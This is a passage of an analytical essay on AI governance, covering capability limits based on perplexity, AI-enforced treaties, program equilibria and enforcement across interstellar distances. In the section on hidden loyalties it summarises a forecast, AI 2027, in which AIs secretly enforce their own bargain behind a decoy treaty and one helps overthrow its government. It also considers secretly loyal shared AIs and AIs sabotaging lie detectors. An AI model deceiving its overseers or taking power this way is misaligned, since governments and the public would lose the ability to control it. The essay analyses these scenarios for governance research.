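On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring ability by "perplexity", or how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

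A limit on ability would avoid the main weakness of a limit on computing, which is that better algorithms let developers build more capable models without exceeding it. Ability could be measured by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is easy to calculate. Two companies could run each other's models on the same secret text in a sealed environment and compare the results without exchanging the models.

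But Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. The exchange shows more willingness to accept limits than the summits did, but the companies have not agreed on what to measure, and a limit on finished models would come too late if a model were already dangerous during training.

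### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A singleton has to be able to bind its strongest member, enforce decisions without that member's help and stop it from breaking out. Between the United States and China, MIRI's draft would probably fail all three tests at first. Neither country could outvote the other on a council of two. If Washington resumed training, Beijing and its partners would have to stop it with their own forces. Either country could also seize the monitored data centres on its territory, and might then need only months to make up the progress it had given up.

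For most other countries, the same treaty would feel much more like a singleton. Brazil, for example, could not make its own advanced chips, would have no seat on the council at first, and would face sanctions or sabotage if it started a forbidden project. The United States and China would jointly govern one important part of every other country's affairs while remaining independent of each other.

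The treaty would become a singleton for its two strongest members if a larger council could overrule them and could shut down their chips itself before they could break out. The two could agree to a long breakout time without giving a council these powers. For instance, they might scrap most of their advanced chips and close the factories that make them, so that either would need several years to rebuild. Each would keep its army, its veto and its right to withdraw. This arrangement would still be multipolar, but it could stop large AI projects about as well as a singleton for as long as dangerous AI required many chips.

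Such a treaty might not last. The 1987 missile treaty remained in force for 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. If a treaty between two AI powers had a 2% chance each year of one of them withdrawing, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. A withdrawal need not lead to catastrophe if the breakout time is long, because the other countries would have several years to persuade the country that left to return or to negotiate a new treaty. If the breakout time were only a few weeks, they might have to choose between attacking that country and joining the race.

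## Agreements that AI systems would enforce

A government can break an AI treaty because its officials and machines still do whatever it orders. Rival governments could stay independent but give up some of that control by having AI systems enforce their agreements.

### Why promises wear out

An ordinary treaty does little to change what a country could gain by cheating later. Countries usually comply because they fear how others would respond. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that this fear disappears if cheating would bring an advantage so large that the cheat no longer cares about the response. The legal proposal *Treaty-Following AI* raises the same worry about promises to share the benefits of AI. Countries that expect the leading country to break its promise may refuse to sign.

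An AI system might make a more credible promise than a government, because others could examine the system first. Two countries could exchange copies of the programs that will make a decision, study them, and check later that the same programs are still running.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have considered such programs since the 1980s. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how they could produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Take the earlier AI race in which each country gets 5 if both are careful and 4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 6 and its careful rival gets 2. Each country now submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit this one:

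*If the other program is identical to this one, be careful. Otherwise, accelerate.*

The programs match, so both countries are careful and each gets 5. A country that submits any other program makes its rival accelerate, so it gets at most 4. Neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a "program equilibrium".

Two programs that always accelerate are also in equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible but guarantees neither cooperation nor fairness. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this race, that minimum is 4. The two countries could therefore submit identical programs that let country A accelerate 30% of the time while B is always careful, and that make each country accelerate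 if the other's program differs. A would get 5.3 and B only 4.1, but B would get no more than 4 by submitting a different program.

Exact matching is fragile, because a single extra space makes two programs different. Two countries that wrote cooperative programs separately would almost certainly end up racing. In later work, known as open-source game theory, a program can respond to what the other program does, even if the two are written differently.

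*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No opponent can exploit it, because a valid proof is never wrong. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The code of the two programs shows that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

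Programs can also simulate each other, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes. In one design, a program cooperates at once with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the other program, which may run the first one, and copies the result. This chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. A rival that always accelerated would get about 4.1, less than the 5 it could get by cooperating. With three players, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there would be more than 600 simulations at the tenth level. The programs can avoid this by sharing random numbers, so that all the simulations stop together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that fair programs built in different ways can still cooperate, so rivals might not have to agree on one design.

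Rivals are unlikely to show each other everything. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. The amount of transparency needed depends on how much a cheat could gain. In the race above, a cheat gets 6 if its rival doesn't notice and 4 if its rival does, so a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 100 instead of 6, the chance would have to be about 99%.

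These programs are only a few lines long, but their behaviour still surprises the people who study them. Critch and colleagues found some pairs that unexpectedly cooperate and others that unexpectedly defect. They also listed ten open problems. One was what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled it only in November 2026. Nobody can yet prove from a large AI model's weights how it will behave, so Tennenholtz's crude test may be more useful for real AI than the cleverer ones. Two countries can easily confirm that they hold identical copies of a model by comparing hashes, though they would still need to know what the model will do.

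### A shared AI with one job

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that rivals who disagree about values but are willing to compromise could design AI systems together and give them the military power to enforce the compromise. This could keep such agreements from weakening over time, but only if people can give an AI whatever goals they choose, which nobody can yet do reliably.

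*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes such a system in one of its two endings. In July 2028 the leading American and Chinese AIs agree to design Consensus-1, an AI whose first duty is to enforce a treaty, even if it is later retrained or given other orders. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. They do this at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the new AIs, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

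*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each country keep its own AI agents rather than share an enforcer. The agents would obey their government's orders except those that would breach the treaty. Human officials who are told to break a treaty sometimes refuse or tell a journalist, but an AI loyal only to its government might do neither. It might also break the treaty without an order because it judged that this would help, and other countries couldn't tell whether the government was responsible. Treaty-following agents would reduce these dangers and might allow less intrusive inspections. But a government could still give the forbidden work to an AI that isn't bound by the treaty.

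### A compromise between goals

A treaty enforcer prevents particular acts. Rivals could instead give their AIs a common goal that combines what each side wants. If country A's interests had weight w, the AIs would choose whatever gave the highest total of

w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B)

Suppose country A has a weight of 60%. If every doubling of its resources is worth the same to a country, the best division gives A 60% of the total. But if value is proportional to resources, the best division gives A everything, because each unit counts for more when it goes to A than to country B. B would therefore want guaranteed shares. A comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives an example in which Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to distribute.

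Compromise is easier if the two sides want different things. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI cares little about Earth, so it lets the American AI do almost as it likes there and takes a share of space instead.

The weights would probably reflect each side's strength when it signed. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that when parties bargain freely, their gains are typically proportional to what they started with. A country that expected to fall behind would therefore want to sign early, while one that expected to pull ahead would want to wait.

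A shared goal could remove much of the temptation to cheat, since each country's AI would also be working for the other side. The AIs could also make themselves dependent on each other. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, describes two rival AIs that guard against betrayal by mixing hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout one company's work, in something like a corporate merger. But the arrangement would last only if neither government could retrain its AI, so each would be giving up control of everything its AI did, a much larger sacrifice than accepting one prohibition.

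### A prize too big to fight over

A third approach relies on the gains from cooperation. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) considers what would happen if humanity had a thousand times as many resources. His 2024 essay of the same title argues that the difference between 50% and 90% of that total would seem small from today's position, because either share would be an enormous improvement. Trying to grab the larger share would risk a conflict that could destroy everything.

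Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its own resources equally. Each can accept half of a larger total or try to seize 90% of it, and a country that tries and fails ends up with what it has now. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41% when the total grows by 50%, or above 92% when the total grows a thousandfold.

The result depends on what the loser keeps. If a failed attempt still left the country with 10% of the new total, it would need a 73% chance of success however large the total became. The result also depends on how much the country values extra resources. With thousandfold growth, a government that valued every unit equally would accept a 56% chance of success, even if failure meant losing all its gains.

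Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He thinks countries with very unequal resources could still be secure from one another, but leaves that argument for later work. He also stresses that his case concerns a single decision about a huge expansion, made before it happens. Once countries were a thousand times richer, doubling their wealth might look as attractive as it does now. The prospect of huge gains could therefore persuade rivals to sign an agreement, but they might still need an enforcer to make it last.

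### Hidden loyalties, hidden systems and threats

The enforcer doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to attack before its rival built superintelligence, the deal that would have prevented war failed because nobody could enforce it. If an enforcer were at least 78% likely to hold the rival to its promise, the state would do better not to attack.

Even that much confidence would be hard to reach, because either country might secretly make the shared AI loyal to itself. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so undetected, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. The country with the weaker AI would have more to fear, because it might not detect what the other country's stronger AI could hide.

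In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government approves a treaty that is a decoy. The machinery meant to enforce it secretly enforces a different bargain between the American and Chinese AIs, and the Chinese AI later helps overthrow the government. Lie detectors don't solve the problem, because China would distrust American ones and its own AIs might sabotage any that China built. Governments that need AI to check AI would have this weakness, though the story is not evidence that such a betrayal would happen. Bostrom is more hopeful about treaties made after superintelligence exists, because their designers would have its help or be superintelligent themselves.

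Neither side can be allowed to keep a second, secret system. Controlling most of the chips might prevent a war, but it would not be enough if a small hidden cluster could train a catastrophic AI, so the agreement would still need hardware inspections. Bostrom adds that questioning leaders with perfect lie detection might not reveal a secret project, because a leader could order subordinates to cheat and then have the memory of the order erased. His remedy is to start testing officials' intentions regularly before anyone could have arranged this.

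Rendall and colleagues expect the ability to make binding commitments to create opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. In Bostrom's example, one party irrevocably commits itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains, which leaves the other to choose between 1% and nothing. The other party could have protected itself by committing earlier to refuse unfair offers, so whoever commits first has the advantage. If two parties each commit to taking at least 60%, no deal is possible. If two governments made incompatible commitments backed by military threats, they could start a war that neither was able to call off. A treaty could ban such commitments, but countries would have to sign it before anyone had made one.

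### Is a narrow enforcer a singleton?

The AI agreements give different results on the three tests for a singleton:

| Arrangement | Binds the strongest member? | Acts without its help? | Prevents a breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI that controls most chips | Yes, within the treaty | Yes | Yes, unless a small hidden project is enough |
| Treaty-following agents in each country | Only while the country uses them | No | Only if replacing them takes long enough |
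| AIs with a shared compromise goal | Yes, if nobody can retrain them | Yes, if nobody can retrain them | Yes, unless someone builds another AI in secret |
| Large gains and no enforcer | No | No | No |

A jointly built enforcer with a narrow mandate could therefore act as a singleton in controlling dangerous AI, while countries stayed independent in every other way and kept their own taxes, laws and borders.

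Those who think that only a singleton can provide durable security can say that such agreements would require one. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that an agency able to enforce treaties on the vital security interests of rival states would in effect have to be a singleton. His 2005 paper also counts as a singleton a world whose advanced powers all hold fundamentally the same values, which could describe AIs with a shared compromise goal. And an AI that could overrule both the United States and China about AI could probably overrule them about anything else, so its mandate would stay narrow only as long as its goals stayed narrow.

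Opponents can reply that enforcing a contract is different from ruling. A bank that holds a deposit until a house sale is complete doesn't govern the buyer and seller. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that personal AIs could find partners, negotiate terms and test in advance whether everyone would keep an agreement, without a central broker. The strong claim would be false if treaty-following agents were enough to keep the world safe. If safety required a shared enforcer, opponents would have to accept a central authority over AI, but could still reject the world government that most of them fear.

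If the members can switch the enforcer off together, it remains their tool, although countries outside the agreement may see little difference. If they can't, an AI holds the highest authority over a matter of survival, and calling the world multipolar leaves out the most important fact about it. But a joint off switch, like an expiry date, would make the protection less durable.

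## What distance and the speed of light change

An AI enforcer, like a police force, is useful only if it can act in time. That is fairly easy on Earth, where a signal can reach anyone in a fraction of a second, but it becomes much harder once people live around other stars. If a colony d light years away rebels, the news takes d years to reach the authority. A fleet that travels at a fraction v of the speed of light then needs another d/v years to get there, so the total delay in years is

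d + d/v

| Colony | News arrives after | A fleet at half light speed arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star, 4.2 light years away | 4.2 years | About 13 years |
| 50 light years away | 50 years | 150 years |
| 1,000 light years away | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Far edge of the galaxy, about 75,000 light years away | 75,000 years | 225,000 years |

Suppose rebels need ten years to build a weapon that nobody can stop. If news of their work reached Earth at light speed and an authority there sent enforcers at half that speed, the enforcers would arrive in time only if the rebels were within 3.3 light years, and no star other than the Sun is that close. Even if the enforcers travelled at almost the speed of light, the limit would be about 5 light years, and the only other star system within that distance is Alpha Centauri. Further out, the authority would have to station its enforcers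 in advance and trust them to stay loyal.

### A government for the Solar System

The first independent colony within reach, probably on Mars, would end any singleton that governed only the Earth. Deudney, who proposed a non-hierarchical federation to control nuclear weapons, opposes settling space in *Dark Skies* (2020), partly for this reason. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, quotes Deudney's warning that Earth's government would become "one of many world governments". Colonies might fight one another or Earth, perhaps by steering asteroids into their enemies. Deudney also fears that such threats would push a free government on Earth towards tyranny, whereas without colonies it would have no outside enemy to arm against.

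Crawford would make every colony part of an interplanetary federation from the day the colony is founded. Deudney measures "effective distance" by the time a message takes, and Crawford points out that the Solar System is small by this measure. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787 a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks, yet both states joined the same federation.

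This comparison leaves out enforcement. In 1787 soldiers could travel about as fast as letters, but a spacecraft with today's engines needs more than six months to reach Mars. A federation could still respond to many violations in that time, especially if it had forces nearby. It could not govern other star systems in the same way, because an official 50 light years away would wait a century for a reply.

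### Would our descendants fight?

Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argued in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to endless war. People who spread across the galaxy would evolve, or redesign themselves, into many species with different minds, religions and politics. Many would distrust one another, and they would be too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because a defeated colony might not know who had attacked it and its retaliation could take centuries to arrive. Torres concludes that with colonization, "the longer the delay, the better" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

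Replying to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković expects beings who design their own successors to leave behind aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives, because these traits came from biological evolution. But Ćirković also argues there that an AI that wanted to make spaceships would outcompete one that wanted to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. That is also natural selection, and it could favour aggressive designs if aggression helped them spread.

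Ćirković is more convincing on distance. Torres treats all space settlement alike, but communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars resemble those in ancient empires, particularly if people live much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more would cut societies off from one another as Torres describes.

Ćirković also doubts that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres fears. Tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release, and the process would last at least tens of millions of years. This estimate doesn't cover a weapon that killed the galaxy's inhabitants but left its stars alone, which would need far less energy.

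Ćirković's last objection is political. He says that if diversity makes war inevitable, Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity everywhere, by force if necessary, because minds and cultures will also diverge on Earth, where enemies can reach one another much more easily. He adds in a footnote that much of this objection could apply to Bostrom's singleton.

### Dangers that spread by themselves

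People who hope humanity will outlive its time of perils often count on settling other worlds, since an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet would spare the rest. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, accepts that settlement protects against local disasters but argues that it makes disasters that could spread from star to star on their own more likely. Every independent system would be another place where one could start. The table gives Stone's guesses for four of these dangers.

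| Danger | How it would spread | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would then end a galactic civilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | They copy themselves in each system and attack its inhabitants | 100% | 75% | Future engineering that no known law of physics forbids |
| Hostile superintelligence | It uses any of the other dangers | 100% | 80% | Future engineering |
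| Vacuum decay | Empty space changes to a more stable state, in a bubble that destroys all matter and grows at the speed of light | 50% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Strange matter | It converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | Speculative physics |

Stone's list also includes time travel and changes to the constants of nature. These are even more speculative, and Stone gives each a 10% chance of being possible. Ćirković calls it irresponsible to assert that the vacuum is unstable while physicists lack a complete theory. Even if it is unstable, nobody knows whether any technology could trigger its decay. Cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than any accelerator has reached without triggering decay, although a future civilization might create conditions that have never occurred naturally.

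If such a disaster is possible, the formula for many independent actors gives a low chance of avoiding one over long periods. Suppose 100 million star systems each have a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting one. The chance of avoiding a disaster is about 37% over 10,000 years and less than 0.01% over 100,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, each system's yearly risk would have to be about one in a billion billion.

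Stone therefore considers disaster nearly certain in a galaxy of independent systems. This conclusion holds only if the danger is real, nobody can stop it once it starts, and each system's chance of starting it never falls to zero. Nobody could stop vacuum decay, if it can happen at all, but a prepared system might be able to destroy replicating machines.

Disaster also requires colonies that are numerous, independent and powerful enough to cause it, so changing any one of these conditions would help. If triggering vacuum decay took the energy of a hundred stars, limiting each colony to one star would prevent it, as long as somebody stopped colonies from pooling their resources. People could stay near home and send out only machines that gather energy and materials. They could also live in virtual worlds, with no control over the machines outside. All these remedies need someone to enforce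 them, and a limit on energy wouldn't prevent a disaster that took very little energy to cause.

Distance could eventually offer some protection. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so after about 100 billion years not even a bubble travelling at the speed of light will be able to cross from one cluster of galaxies to another.

### Why distance may favour the defender

Independent systems could be much safer if attacking across interstellar space were far harder than defending. An attacker might use a powerful laser, a very fast projectile or an invasion fleet, and distance weakens all three.

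A laser beam arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light, but it can't change direction after it leaves. An attacker 50 light years away sees the target as it was 50 years ago, and the beam takes another 50 years to arrive. If a habitat drifting in deep space has meanwhile changed its speed by one kilometre per second, it could be over 3 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it.

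A projectile travelling at 90% of light speed would carry the energy of about 28 million tons of TNT per kilogram. A defender who saw it launched from 50 light years away would have more than five years to prepare. A sideways push of one metre per second while the projectile was still a light year away would make it miss by about 35,000 kilometres, more than five times the Earth's radius. The projectile could steer back towards its target, but it would need enough fuel to correct its course after each push.

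An invasion fleet has to slow down before it arrives, and its engines would probably be visible for years as it did. Braking also takes a lot of fuel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that a fusion-powered probe would have to weigh about 20 kilograms when it set out to bring 30 grams to rest from half light speed. At the same ratio, a 1,000-tonne warship would have to start at about 670,000 tonnes. On arrival, it would face a defender with the industry of a whole star system.

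The attacker might also gain nothing by winning. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, which would leave the invader with a loss. Ćirković adds that an invader could take one of the billions of undefended stars instead. But neither argument applies to an attacker who wants to destroy a rival rather than rob it.

Stone believes that attack will win in the end, though he admits he is in the minority among people who have discussed the question with him. Nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build. Stone can't imagine a defence against replicating machines that study a target's defences and redesign themselves to beat them. The machines could also settle quietly in an undefended system nearby and build up industry there, so the defender would lose the advantage of distance.

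A surprise attack could be easier than the calculations above assume. A light sail pushed by a distant laser needs no engine, and an attacker could launch more projectiles than anyone could deflect. Defenders also get less warning when projectiles travel faster or start closer. At 99% of light speed, a projectile from 50 light years away would arrive only six months after the light from its launch. The case for defence is therefore much stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars.

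A planet is an easy target at any distance, because it can't dodge and astronomers can predict its orbit far in advance. To benefit fully from distance, people would have to live in many moving habitats, watch for approaching objects, and search their own system for hostile machines. That search might require intensive surveillance, so each system could have a strict government even if all the systems were independent and at peace with each other.

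If distance and the speed of light favour defence, they would protect rebels from a central government as well as colonies from one another. A government on Earth couldn't conquer a colony that broke the rules, but it might not need to, because the colony couldn't easily harm anyone else. If they favour attack, the government could punish a rebellious colony but might be unable to stop it from striking first. Only enforcers already stationed at the colony could prevent the attack.

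### The race for unclaimed stars

Even colonies that never fought could still compete for stars. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlers who share no government and can't enforce claims to empty systems, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. Settlers arrive, build up resources and send out new ships. If they travel a distance x at speed v, after spending a time s at each stop, their average speed is

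x / (s + x/v)

Suppose each trip covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, taking 20 years. Settlers who send out new ships after another 20 years advance at a quarter of light speed on average, while those who first spend 180 years building a lasting society advance at a twentieth of light speed. After 10,000 years, the hasty settlers have spread 2,500 light years and the careful ones 500. If both spread outward across a flat disc, the careful group reaches at most 4% of the area the hasty group does.

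In Hanson's model, the settlers at the frontier are eventually those who care most about staying there. Each colony sends out many ships, but on average only one survives to found another colony, because the settlers would have used any surplus to move faster. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) illustrates the moral stakes with two imaginary civilizations. The "Eudaimonians" fill star systems with people who live rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" care only about expanding as fast as possible. If the Locusts have a large advantage, they could consume most of the accessible universe to fuel their expansion.

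Hanson's result depends on many generations of short trips, which give selection time to work. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization could skip most of those generations. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the material to build solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's output could then launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a machine that could copy itself and send the copies to other stars, so settlers could reach almost every star in two or three generations.

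Selection for haste is weaker when trips are long. A journey of 2,500 light years at half light speed takes 5,000 years, so the careful settlers' extra 160 years of preparation would make them arrive only about 3% later. If they used those years to make their ships travel at 52% of light speed, they would arrive 32 years before the hasty settlers.

Sandberg finds that when two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins every target it wants, because it can copy the other's launches with faster probes. The poorer group can still win if its rival is careless. In one example, the richer group sends its ships straight to a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need about 360 years for the same trip, but it arrives after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars.

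Sandberg doubts that settlement would waste a large share of the universe's resources, but warns that conflict could still waste a great deal if groups lost contact before agreeing on good rules. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) also says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A common authority could prevent a wasteful race for distant stars by recognizing claims to them before anyone set out, if the settlers would still respect those claims when they arrived.

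### The same rules on every ship

Colonies might coordinate without communicating if every ship carried the same values and enforcement system. Each star system would then have its own AI to prevent dangerous experiments and stop unauthorized launches, and it could act within hours without orders from Earth. Identical copies of the AI could even make joint plans without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do in a given situation by working out what it would do itself. This resembles the agreement between identical programs described earlier, although colonies would often face different situations.

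Bostrom's broad definition might count the result as one singleton, but the result would fail the stricter tests because no central body could overrule a colony's enforcer or act against it in time. A more accurate description is many identical singletons, one for each star. Each would have the powers of a world government within its own system, and peace between systems would depend on every copy keeping the same goals.

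The copies could drift apart. Error correction could preserve their original instructions, but enforcers that learn from experience would learn different things in different places. Suppose 100 million copies each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of becoming dangerous. The chance that none becomes dangerous in 10,000 years is less than 0.01%.

Several independent enforcers in each system would reduce this risk. If each system had three, and a disaster required all three to go wrong in the same century, the chance of even one disaster in 10,000 years would be about one in 100 million billion. The enforcers in a system could also stop one another without crossing interstellar space. But a hidden flaw in the original design could make all three fail together, along with every other copy in the galaxy.

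Updates from Earth could correct such a flaw, but they would take 50 years to reach a colony 50 light years away. Anyone who controlled the transmitter, or could forge its messages, would also have power over every colony. If the enforcers refused all updates, nobody could seize control that way, but the founders' mistakes would spread to every colony and stay there.

Stone thinks a galactic authority would have to travel ahead of settlers or with them, know every route to disaster, see every attempt and be impossible to overthrow. Stone notes that much of this list describes God, and admits that the plan has "very authoritarian vibes". If defence is strong and few dangers can spread, the authority might be able to ban only a few experiments and otherwise let each colony govern itself.

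A single ship without the enforcement system could undo the plan. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) concludes that groups fleeing a more powerful authority would probably leave at a large fraction of light speed, or expand quickly to claim as much as possible. If fugitives left at 99% of light speed with a 20-year head start, a pursuer travelling at 99.5% would need almost 4,000 years to catch them. By then, the fugitives could have settled thousands of stars.

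### Before the first ship leaves

A speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview suggests that people might want to settle some things for all their descendants before they are too far apart to coordinate. How soon they need to do this depends on how fast the first ship travels. A ship travelling at 5% of light speed takes 1,000 years to reach a star 50 light years away. Another ship travelling at half light speed could leave almost 900 years later and still arrive first. Stone accepts that a later mission could probably catch up with the first settlers and invite them to join a common system, though they might refuse.

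A commenter on Stone's essay thinks the problem will never arise, because a superintelligence will control the physical world long before anyone settles another star. Stone replies that the first mission might leave sooner. Stone cites forecasters whose median date for sending people to another star is 2248, which leaves a lot of time for either prediction to come true. If superintelligence does come first, it could help enforce an agreement, but the agreement would still have to exist before the ships left.

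The point of no return is therefore the first launch of self-copying machines that nobody can overtake. They could then spread quickly by astronomical standards. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts the astronomer Michael Hart's estimate that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years.

For now, such a launch would be hard to hide. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission-powered probe weighs 35 tonnes, and accelerating one to half light speed would take at least 80% as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. A narrow treaty that monitored very large energy projects might be enough to prevent a launch. Once many groups could each collect a noticeable share of the Sun's output, or build much lighter probes, a launch might look like an ordinary use of power.

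Waiting to settle other stars would do little harm if nobody else was competing for them. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the risk of a large asteroid wiping out humanity is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, waiting 1,000 years would add only about a 0.001% risk, and people could meanwhile build settlements in the Solar System as a refuge from other disasters. Ćirković worries more that the delay would become permanent and that another, possibly hostile, species would take the galaxy instead.

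If no danger can spread between stars and defence is strong, colonies could leave without a common authority and still be reasonably safe from one another. If even one unstoppable danger is real, every ship capable of founding an independent civilization would need reliable safeguards before it left. Nobody yet knows which is true, so there is a good case for delaying such launches until physicists know more. But a delay of 1,000 years would require every group capable of a launch to keep an agreement for that long.
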